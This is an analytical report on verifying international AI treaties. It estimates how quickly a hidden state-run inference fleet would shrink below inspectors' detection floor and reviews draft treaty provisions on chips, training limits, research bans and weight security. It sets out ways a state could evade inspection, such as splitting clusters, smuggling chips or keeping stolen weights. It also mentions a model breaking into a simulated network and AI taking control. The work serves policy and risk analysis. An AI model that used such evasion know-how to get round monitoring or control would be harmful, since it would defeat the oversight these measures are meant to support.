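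A treaty might prevent much of this smuggling, because the export controls included no system for tracking every chip after its sale. But the smugglers were mostly private businesses, and a state that broke a treaty would have far greater resources. The quantities smuggled are also large compared with the smallest detectable data center. One percent of Epoch AI's central estimate is 6,600 H100-equivalents, which would fit in a single site below 10 MW.

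Smuggling figures show how easily chips escape a count, but they are weaker evidence of how well a state could hide data centers from inspectors. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so buyers have little need to conceal the buildings that house them.

### Layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use equipment: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies.

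Inspectors have to confirm that owners accurately report how they use declared chips, that this use follows the rules, that the chips are not also used for unreported work, and that no large cluster is hidden. Baker and colleagues point out that a careful violator will choose whichever form of cheating is least likely to be caught. If inspectors had a 95% chance of detecting misuse in declared data centers but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden one, the chance of catching such a violator would be 20%, and better monitoring of declared sites would not raise it.

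The equipment can help keep registered chips from leaving declared sites, but it can't reveal chips that were never registered. To find those, inspectors depend mainly on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well whistleblower programs would work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

The chance that someone reports a secret site depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it each year, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18% within a year and 87% within ten years, so a long treaty gives inspectors more chances to learn of even a small site. If the state chose its staff so carefully that each person's chance fell to 0.1% a year, the ten-year figure for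 20 people would be only 18%.

The prospects for verifying limits on deployment in declared data centers are fairly good. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, finds that with a serious effort, states could verify rules on development and deployment in data centers within a few years. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, though they warn that much of the equipment does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested. In their scheme, owners would declare the models they run, along with the inputs and outputs. Inspectors could then check for required filters, or for the use of a model suspended under the agreement, without seeing trade secrets. Testing only companies' public products would miss private uses such as cyberattacks.

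Small deployments are harder to verify even in declared data centers. Baker and colleagues doubt that interviews or whistleblowers would reliably expose a small deployment, because it needs so few people, and its power use could fall within the sensors' margin of error. Chip security features and network taps might still work. They could keep a model's weights encrypted so that only monitored chips could read them, which would let inspectors account for every use. But this wouldn't cover a copy that a state has already stolen or downloaded.

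Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement is likely to keep a fixed capability out of reach indefinitely. They would use verification mainly to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. States could gain more time by restricting chip production and perhaps expensive experiments on new algorithms, an option Baker and colleagues call costly.

### How far the floor could move

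Intelligence agencies may be able to find sites much smaller than 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis of open sources, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but does not rule out detecting smaller ones. Agencies can also combine methods. A building that looks ordinary from above may use a suspicious amount of electricity, and an informant can direct inspectors to a site that a satellite search would miss. Sensors placed near a suspected building can then confirm the suspicion by detecting the vibration and noise of cooling equipment, though they cannot be used to search a whole country.

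Deliberate concealment raises the minimum size at which a data center can be found. Koopmanschap and Barten think a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000. They describe the uncertainty as large, and nobody has published a test of detection methods against a state trying to evade them.

The size of the smallest detectable data center is therefore uncertain by at least a factor of ten, but this matters less to a treaty's planners because the number of chips needed for a given task keeps falling. If that number falls by 3× a year, being able to detect data centers a tenth the size would keep the fleet detectable for about two more years. At 4.6× a year, the rate for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, it would add only a year and a half.

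## One hidden fleet over a ten-year treaty: a worked estimate

Suppose a treaty bans every model above some level of capability, and one state secretly keeps such a model for work that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents on the day of signature. That is about a fifth of the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had for running its models in 2025. Suppose also that inspectors find every site with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more and miss every smaller one. This report's own calculation, below, estimates how long the fleet would stay large enough to find. The 100,000 and 10,000 figures are round numbers chosen for illustration.

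### The crossing time

If the fleet needed for the same work shrinks by a factor of g each year, then after t years the state needs

N = N₀ ÷ g^t

where N₀ is the fleet at signature. The fleet reaches the detection floor, Nf, when g^t equals N₀ ÷ Nf. Taking logarithms gives the crossing time:

t = ln(N₀ ÷ Nf) ÷ ln(g)

At 3× a year, for example, ln(10) is 2.30 and ln(3) is 1.10, so the fleet drops below the floor after 2.1 years.

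| Efficiency rate, per year | Situation it roughly fits | Years to reach 10,000 | Years to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | One stolen model, no new chips | 8.8 | 17.6 |
| 3× | Better models available, no new chips | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 4.7× | Market price of a two-year-old capability level | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 13× | Average market price | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Lowering the floor to 1,000 doubles each time to the crossing, because ln(100) is twice ln(10). A workload ten times as large would add the same number of years. At 3× a year, a tenfold error in the floor or the workload moves the crossing by 2.1 years, while the choice of rate moves it by almost eight years.

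The formula is more believable for the first few years than for the tenth, because the price data cover only about five years and a capable model needs a certain amount of memory just to store learned information. After ten years at 3× a year, the formula implies that the state would need fewer than two H100-equivalents to do what once took 100,000.

The formula also assumes that the whole fleet is in one place. A state that split it among eleven sites would be below the floor at each of them from the first day, but inspectors would be more likely to find one. The crossing time also doesn't account for how the state gets its chips. But once the fleet is down to 10,000 H100-equivalents, it is about 1.5% of what smugglers are thought to have brought into China by the end of 2025.

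### Which rate applies

The slowest gains go to a state with one stolen model and no source of new chips. Nobody has measured the rate for this case, and 1.3× is an assumption about how fast its serving software might improve. (Gundlach and colleagues' hardware gain per dollar is also 1.3× a year, but that is a coincidence.)

A constant rate suits this case poorly because the software gains run out. Epoch AI fitted its model of inference to 111 test runs and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their nominal arithmetic speed and 30% of their nominal memory bandwidth. Perfect software could speed up the work by at most 1.5× where arithmetic is the limit and 3.3× where memory is. A well-run fleet of 100,000 chips would shrink to between 30,000 and 65,000 and stay there, large enough for inspectors to find throughout the treaty. Storing the weights in fewer bits or training the model to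 reason more briefly could shrink the fleet further, but these would mostly be one-time savings. But a state that began with bad software might cut its fleet to a tenth of its size within weeks.

Zhu's price index for unchanged models also suggests slow progress. It fell by 0.10 log points a year, which would put the crossing 23 years away. However, a provider's costs can fall well before its posted prices do.

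The 3× rate applies to a state that can keep replacing its model with better ones but can't replace its chips. Under Tadepalli's 90% interval for this rate, 1.54× to 6.75× a year, the crossing comes after 1.2 to 5.3 years. For software tasks, the measured trend is weak enough that the evidence doesn't rule out a fleet that never shrinks.

Market prices give the fastest rates. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls 4.7× a year two years after a model first reaches it, and Roodman's average over all ages is 13×. Some of that fall comes from thinner profit margins and more computation per dollar, neither of which reduces a fleet measured in H100-equivalents. The 13× rate is therefore best treated as an upper bound, though not a strict one, because rising chip rents can hide physical gains. But to match it, a fleet would have to shrink almost three times as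 much each year as the open-weight price trend implies.

### Counting chips or counting megawatts

The table leaves out gains in arithmetic speed from new chips because the H100-equivalent already adjusts for them. The fleet at signature could be 100,000 H100s or 40,000 GB300s, and the table would be the same.

It is less clear how much of the total hardware gain this adjustment removes. In its study of a possible compute crunch, Epoch AI projects that the world's capacity to run a fixed model will grow 3.4× a year, the same as its arithmetic capacity, even though memory bandwidth is growing 4.1×. If that is right, the adjustment removes nearly all of the gain. But Jason Li's later index puts the growth of agent capacity at 1.8 times that of arithmetic over one year. A state that could keep buying the latest chips as well as switching models might then gain 3 × 1.8, or about 5.3× a year,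 which would bring the crossing forward from 2.1 years to 1.4. This may count some gains twice, since better chips could account for part of the 3×.

Power is different, because computing power per watt grows about 1.6× a year. If the floor stays at 10 MW, the number of H100-equivalents that fit under it grows just as fast, and the crossing time becomes

t = ln(N₀ ÷ Nf) ÷ ln(1.6 × g)

If a state can keep renewing its chips, the estimate falls from 2.1 years to 1.5 at 3×, and from 8.8 years to 3.1 at 1.3×.

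Replacing the hardware once could shrink the fleet as much as several years of better software. By Epoch AI's index, a GB300 has 25 times the agentic capacity of an H100, so 4,000 GB300s could replace 100,000 H100s running the same model. They would count as 10,000 H100-equivalents, exactly at the floor. Their 56 racks would draw up to 8 MW before cooling, compared with about 100 MW for the old fleet. Floor space would shrink even more, since each rack would replace 225 eight-chip servers. Well-tuned H100s may do better than the index implies. Still, a state that signed with a fleet of old chips and then smuggled in a few thousand new ones might be able to hide its fleet without a better model.

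### What fits in one megawatt

The same figures show how much work an undetected site could do today. A 1 MW site could hold five GB300 racks, which together draw up to 0.7 MW, leaving 0.3 MW for cooling and other equipment. Their 360 chips count as 900 H100-equivalents. At the 57.5 agents per chip that Nvidia reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the site would run 20,700 agents at 30 tokens per second each. With 1,000 H200s instead, it would run about 1,400 agents.

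Epoch AI's compute-crunch study gives a similar figure for Kimi K2.6, about 18,000 agents with prompts of 25,000 tokens. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, the figure drops to 1,500.

The equivalent number of people depends heavily on how one converts tokens into work. Epoch AI tried two conversions in 2025 to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy, putting GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. The first used the speed of human thought, roughly 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second used METR's software tasks, on which GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a full day's work. Combining the two, Epoch AI estimated about 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain would give only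 about 100,000.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used working hours instead. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, the same as 4.2 full-time employees. The table shows each method's result for the 1 MW site, assuming its agents write without pausing.

| Method | Full-time workers equal to 20,700 agents |
|---|---|
| Hours worked | 87,000 |
| Tokens, at the speed of human thought | 220,000 |
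| Tokens, as GPT-5 used them on software tasks | 6,700–67,000 |
| Workers per H100-equivalent, as estimated for OpenAI in 2025 | 13,000 |

None of these numbers allows for the quality of the work or for jobs the model can't do. Real agents also pause while they wait for tools, which lowers the two token-based figures.

The choice of model affects the estimate at least as much as the method does. Li and Bye projected how many GB300-equivalents manufacturers could build with the memory chips shipped from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each could serve. If all of this hardware ran V4 Pro, it could support about 1.9 billion agents at once. Stewart reports that it could support 30 to 170 million agents on the most capable models, including 30 to 60 million on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. An agent on Claude Fable 5 therefore needs 30 to 60 times as much hardware as one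 on V4 Pro, and the 1 MW site could run only about 330 to 650 of them.

By the same ratios, if the 100,000 H100-equivalents in the main example were all H100s, they would run about 230,000 agents on V4 Pro but only 3,600 to 7,300 on a model like Claude Fable 5. For the same number of agents, a treaty aimed at the newest models would therefore start with much larger fleets to look for than one aimed at models that are already cheap to run.

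### How long arms-control treaties have lasted

Major arms-control agreements have lasted for decades. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011 for ten years. The two countries extended it once, to February 2026, although Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and its members then extended it indefinitely. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles, lasted from 1988 until the United States withdrew in 2019.

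Turning the formula around gives the fastest efficiency rate at which the example fleet would still be detectable at the end of each period.

| Agreement | Years | Fastest rate, floor of 10,000 | Fastest rate, floor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year treaty | 10 | 1.26× | 1.58× |
| New START | 15 | 1.17× | 1.36× |
| NPT, initial period | 25 | 1.10× | 1.20× |
| INF Treaty | 31 | 1.08× | 1.16× |

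Even with the lower floor, the fleet would stay above it for New START's 15-year lifespan only if efficiency improved by less than 36% a year. If efficiency tripled each year, the fleet would drop below the higher floor after about two years.

The weapons these treaties covered changed far more slowly. A missile of a given range was about as big in 2019 as in 1988, so inspectors could keep looking for the same thing. The NPT faced a milder version of the problem. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium with about a fiftieth of the electricity that the older diffusion plants needed, which made enrichment easier to hide, but that change took decades to spread. Roodman and Bye found no other transformative technology that became cheaper as quickly as AI has. By their measure, AI's price has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as that of computing.

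### A growing workload

A state may want its fleet to do more each year. If the workload grows by a factor of a per year, the crossing time becomes

t = ln(N₀ ÷ Nf) ÷ ln(g ÷ a)

World AI computing capacity, one yardstick for such growth, has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If a state wanted its covert fleet's output to keep up with that, the fleet would have to grow by 10% a year if efficiency improved 3× a year. If efficiency improved 4.7× a year, the fleet would drop below 10,000 in 6.5 years, and at 13× a year, in 1.7 years.

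This helps a treaty only if the state needs to keep up. It probably doesn't under an agreement that holds everyone else to weaker models, and the original workload stays just as dangerous. A cautious state could also fix the size of its site just below the floor and accept whatever work that allows. At 3× a year, such a site could do a tenth of the original workload at signature, all of it after 2.1 years, and 24 times as much after five.

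### Gains that slow as a capability ages

For a capability that is brand new when the treaty takes effect, the price falls by a factor of 75 a year. A fleet that shrank at the same rate would drop below 10,000 in about seven months.

A treaty could remain enforceable for much longer against older capabilities, because their prices fall more slowly. Measured in natural logarithms, the yearly fall in price slows from 4.3 to 1.5 over a capability's first two years, a decline of 64%. If it kept declining by 64% every two years, the price of a two-year-old capability would never fall more than another 20-fold. The example fleet would shrink to 10,000 after 2.8 years instead of 1.5 and level off at about 4,900, so inspectors with a detection floor of 1,000 could always find it. If the 3× rate slowed in the same way, the fleet would level off at about 11,700, above even the higher floor of 10,000.

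That would be very good news for a treaty, but the evidence is thin, because two points can't establish the shape of a curve. Part of the slowdown is also probably the end of the early price premium, which never affected the number of chips. The physical rate may therefore start lower than the price trend and slow less.

### Faster progress

Progress may also speed up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) published OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. The measure is perplexity, and a lower value means better predictions. Its logarithm is the pretraining loss.

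*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The LessWrong user gw (2026) objects in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up after reportedly failing to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and the line steepens at almost exactly that time. If gw is right, the jump was largely a one-time gain, and the slope should flatten again.

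The measurements may be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using a small amount of held-out data, and that the figures may not account for a change in how its models split text into tokens.

Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Loss could therefore understate progress in one period and overstate it in another.

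A bigger problem with applying the sevenfold figure to a covert fleet is that a model with lower loss doesn't necessarily take less compute to run. A developer can reduce loss by making a model larger, which then takes more compute to run. Better training methods can let a smaller model reach the same loss, which would shrink the fleet. OpenAI's data don't separate these two effects, so the sevenfold figure can't be used in the crossing-time formula.

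The formula can still show the effect of an acceleration. If efficiency improved twice as fast, so that two years' gains came in one, 3× a year would become 9× and the crossing would come after about one year instead of 2.1. If the speed-up began a year after signature, the crossing would come after 1.5 years. The baseline is already so short that even a large acceleration takes only about a year off it. An acceleration would do more harm to a treaty that relied on slow gains. Doubling the speed of the 1.3× case would bring the crossing forward by more than four years.

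### Uses that need few copies

All these estimates start with a fleet that inspectors can find, but some dangerous uses don't need one. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. Safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the model some extra access.

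If a task needs 100 H100-equivalents and the floor is 10,000, the formula gives a crossing time of minus 4.2 years at 3×, meaning the fleet would already have been too small to find four years before anyone signed the treaty. With a floor of 1,000, the crossing time would still be minus 2.1 years. A state that wanted to attack thousands of networks at once would need more chips, and a shortage of chips could still limit operations on that scale.

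## What treaty drafts do about shrinking compute needs

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits training, chips and research, but does not cap how many copies of an existing model a state may run. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone trains a dangerous model. They concede that if one already existed, controls would also have to cover inference and would be more invasive.

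### Limits on training, chips and research

Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could not get around the limits by calculating in fewer bits, because a 4-bit operation would count as at least one full operation. A developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to submit the code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. It could use only methods on an approved list.

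Each state would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility under inspection within 120 days. Owners could still run existing models on the chips. Moving chips would require approval and 14 days' notice, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

The draft sets a threshold for memory as well as arithmetic speed, and covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB. Six B300s would be exempt based on arithmetic speed alone, but the memory threshold reduces that to four. Those four could still do the agentic work of about 50 H100s, according to Epoch AI's index.

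The research ban covers training methods that would greatly raise capabilities or cut the compute needed, ways to train outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

A technical body would run the system and test new models to see whether the limits need to change. In an emergency, its director-general could change the training limits, the cluster size or the research boundaries immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China, the council's first members, would each have a veto. The agreement has no end date, but its members would review it every three years.

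Without the research ban, the training limits would loosen quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed for training kept falling 3× a year, then three years later the same chips could train an equally capable model in 27 days. After 4.2 years, training such a model would take only 10²² FLOP, so anyone could do it in about a week without asking for approval.

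### What the draft does about inference costs

| Source of cheaper inference | Provision that affects it | What a state could still do |
|---|---|---|
| New base models that need less compute to run | Training limit and approved methods | Use any model published before the agreement |
| Distillation | Post-training limit | Distill a 32-billion-parameter student with about 2% of the limit |
| Shorter reasoning | Post-training limit | Train the model with up to 10²³ FLOP |
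| Fewer bits and faster serving software | Possibly the research ban | Use every published method |
| Better chips | Production tracking and ban on new designs | Use chips it hid before the agreement |

The draft is unclear about whether its research restrictions cover software that runs finished models. Its list of restricted research includes training methods and chips but not this software, but the commentary on the same article lists inference algorithms among the advances that a ban should cover. The technical body would have to decide whether a programmer who makes an old model run twice as fast has broken the rules.

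The cluster limit affects a covert fleet most directly, but a state could split 10,000 H100-equivalents among 625 sites with 16 each. The draft forbids splitting clusters to escape inspection, but Scher and colleagues expect that even a cluster of 100 chips could be quite difficult to find. The memory limit would prevent these sites from running the very largest models, such as Kimi K3, but they could still run DeepSeek V4 Pro.

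Inspectors could connect the chips in declared facilities with slow cables, which would prevent large-scale training but still allow inference. This suits a treaty about training, but a deployment limit would have to restrict inference. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking that an existing model is not doing dangerous work is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That judgment is less convincing now that AI systems such as doubleAI's Maxwell write serving software that outperforms widely used programs.

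### Drafts with higher limits

*How to Catch a GPU* compares these thresholds with those of three other proposals: *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The table converts limits on processing speed into the equivalent number of H100s at 16-bit precision. The last two columns assume that compute needs for both training and inference fall by a factor of three each year.

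| Draft | Training banned above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Clusters regulated above | Years until the ban permits what 10²⁷ FLOP achieves today | Years until work for 10,000 H100s fits in an unregulated cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 16 H100s | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None given | None given | 4.2 | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | About 100 H100s | 0 | 4.2 |
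| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | About 1,000 H100s | 0 | 2.1 |

A training limit 1,000 times lower therefore lasts about six years longer. Every fixed limit loosens at the same rate. The higher limits leave more room for useful models and might be easier to negotiate, but they depend more on licensing to keep dangerous models out of use.

Miotti and colleagues also set an absolute cap on processing speed, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre sets one equivalent to about 100,000. These caps limit running a model as well as training it. But if compute needs fall threefold each year, work that needed 100,000 H100s when the treaty was signed would fit under the lower cap after 2.1 years.

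Miotti and colleagues' draft also requires a licence for changes that make a model more capable, however little compute they take. That rule appears to cover distillation, which a compute threshold misses. Inspectors would still have to detect the distillation.

### Whether limits on compute alone can hold

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed all of these models. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 3× a year, developers could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model within Scher and colleagues' much lower limit after 4.2 years.

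Kaplan adds that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Inspectors who relied on them would overestimate how much compute a dangerous model requires and might set limits too high.

*My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of AI progress, and more training compute and data for the rest. If these causes were independent, a freeze on training compute would leave at least the algorithmic share of progress unaffected.

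Algorithmic progress depends partly on compute, because researchers test new algorithms by training models. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on compute can therefore slow algorithmic progress too, which is the best argument for keeping such limits even if they cannot hold a capability back indefinitely.

Some methods also work better at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a mixture of experts improves efficiency by 1.1× in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4× in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Davidson thinks this effect would do little to slow AI companies that automated their own research. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with older designs suggest that a state confined to small secret runs might be slowed more.

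The 3× rate is less settled than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives estimates of about 3× a year for both training and inference, but also cites Dario Amodei's guess of about 4×. A treaty could slow progress in training efficiency without slowing progress in inference efficiency, or the reverse. The training rate determines how quickly a limit on training compute becomes less restrictive, and the inference rate determines how quickly the number of chips needed for a covert deployment falls.

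### Limits that fall on a schedule

Negotiators could write the expected decline in compute needs into the treaty by dividing every threshold by three each year. Scher and colleagues' training limit would then drop to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years, and the exemption for small clusters would drop from 16 H100-equivalents to one after two and a half years.

As the legal limit fell, inspectors would soon have to visit small businesses and university laboratories, and eventually homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. The limit would also fall well below the size of the smallest hidden facility that inspectors could expect to find, so it would mainly restrict owners who chose to comply.

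Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress. A similar advance would suddenly make the schedule too lenient, while a slow period would make it stricter than necessary.

A limit on measured capability would avoid this problem, because it would not loosen as methods improved. Scher and colleagues would prefer one, but point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan agrees that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but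 sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Even a perfect capability limit would not stop an existing forbidden model from getting cheaper to run.

### Counting every chip

Scher and colleagues' draft requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of AI chips outside large clusters. A stricter treaty could register every chip at the factory and track it until it is destroyed. Scher and Thiergart describe how chips might report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show roughly how far it was from each server. The chip would sign each answer with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

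Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that ideal versions of such security features would take two to five years to develop. Until then, registration would rely on inspectors, cameras and paperwork, and governments would have to let foreigners count chips at sensitive sites. The burden on ordinary users would be small, since few people own even one data-center chip.

The biggest weakness in the drafts is the chips that inspectors miss at the start. If the first count missed 0.1% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, 20,000 would remain hidden. If the compute needed for a given task fell threefold each year, after three years those chips could do work that would have required 540,000 when the treaty was signed.

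The draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country to look for missing chips, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each one unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Both countries would also run their own intelligence efforts, which wouldn't need the council's approval.

### Halting chip production

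The draft would halt chip production at any plant inspectors could not track, and would let the Executive Council limit total output to what is needed to replace old chips and allow modest growth. A complete halt would be easier to verify. It would also end the gains from new hardware, and hidden chips would wear out without being replaced.

Legal users' chips would also wear out, so hospitals, laboratories and companies that rely on AI would have to share a shrinking stock, though better software could offset part of the loss. Scher and colleagues chose monitored production over a halt because they think new chips have large benefits and can feasibly be tracked. They acknowledge that a world without AI chips or the means to make them would be safer in one respect, because a state that broke the agreement might take a decade or more to build what it needed.

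A halt does little to counter better models, since the 2.1-year crossing time in the worked example already assumes that the state gets no new chips. It helps much more against a state limited to one stolen model, so it works best alongside controls on new models and research.

### Restricting research on efficiency

If a ban on research slowed efficiency gains from 3× to 1.5× a year, the example fleet would stay large enough to find for 5.7 years instead of 2.1. Of the measures here, a ban could add the most time against a state that can keep switching models, but it is also the hardest to verify.

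Scher and colleagues are hopeful because few people are involved. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview these people, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

But many more people could do useful research on efficiency. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues admit that a project with a few researchers and ordinary hardware would be hard to detect. Work on serving software often fits that description, and AI systems like Maxwell can do some of it, which leaves inspectors fewer people to interview.

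Inspectors could also monitor the computation that research uses. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose rules for classifying AI companies' work. They consider the boundary of capabilities activities too fuzzy to define perfectly, and would rather restrict some harmless work than miss research that speeds up AI. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This makes sense for slowing frontier companies, but it would exempt much of the research that makes a covert fleet smaller.

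In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log how they use their chips and that independent auditors check the logs. They argue that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, a company with 480,000 H100-equivalents could misreport the use of nearly 29,000. The audits would also miss any chips that inspectors didn't know about.

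Freezing efficiency would do great harm to beneficial uses, because the same methods make AI cheaper for everyone. A clinic or small company that could not afford a new capability at its first price would have to wait. The draft's exemption for research on specific applications would not solve this, since most applications run on general-purpose models. Allowing efficiency research only on weak models would reduce the harm, but many of the methods would also work on forbidden models.

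Governments and scientists have restricted research before. The United States treats nuclear weapons data as secret from the moment it is created, and until 1996 it used export rules to hold back private work on cryptography. In 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. A ban on AI efficiency research would cover a much larger commercial field, with millions of users who gain from each improvement.

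### Guarding model weights

If a state can't obtain a forbidden model, its hidden chips are much less useful. Scher and Thiergart propose securing the data centers that hold the weights and putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group. Each group's connection to the outside would be fast enough to carry text but too slow for the data needed for distributed training.

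A slow connection would also hinder theft. At the speed of DeepSeek's decode nodes in early 2025, 128 chips would produce about 240,000 tokens, or roughly 0.95 megabytes of text, per second. A connection limited to that rate would take about ten days to send out V4 Pro's 850 GB, which might give guards time to notice.

Developers would have to stop publishing the weights of their strongest models. Customers could no longer run those models on their own computers, and outside researchers could no longer study them freely. Security measures also can't take back the many powerful models whose weights are already public.

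Securing a model's weights works better against outsiders than against the government that controls the building where they are stored. A state that wants to keep a copy of its own companies' best model may not need to steal it, so foreign inspectors would have to be present before the agreement took effect. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill from and worse models and algorithms to steal. The same reasoning favours stopping a dangerous capability before anyone trains a model that has it.

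### Short terms and the value of delay

A treaty could expire after two or three years unless its members renewed it with new limits. Negotiators would then need to predict efficiency gains only a few years ahead, and at each renewal they could account for better detection methods and for models that need less compute. The three-year reviews in Scher and colleagues' draft are rather far apart for this purpose. If compute needs fell threefold each year, they would fall 27-fold between reviews, compared with threefold if reviews were yearly.

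Frequent renewal would keep businesses uncertain about which models and chips they could use. It would also give each state a reason to prepare for the treaty's end by training staff, improving its software and keeping as many chips as possible. To prevent such a race, the draft has no end date and requires a withdrawing state to give up or disable its large clusters. Its consensus rule makes the limits hard to weaken but also lets one council member block a necessary tightening. The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows a partial way around deadlock. Its members have never amended it, but they have adapted it through agreements at review conferences held every five years.

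Temporary limits can still be worth having. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a shorter account of the auditing proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting AI capabilities research to 15% of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of rapid self-improvement by AI) by about a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking control, and would use that year to set up a more durable agreement.

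Their plan also shows how limiting research can undermine a limit on deployment. In their example, serving customers rises from 19% to 51% of a company's compute as capabilities research shrinks. The company would then have more reason to make its models cheaper to run, and a covert operator could copy any methods it published.

Scher and colleagues likewise think that a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially, though it might not be long enough. The value of a few years depends on what governments do with them. Defenders could repair vulnerable software, and inspectors could build and test the monitoring equipment that most of these drafts rely on. If neither happened, governments would face a smaller and better-hidden fleet when those years ended.
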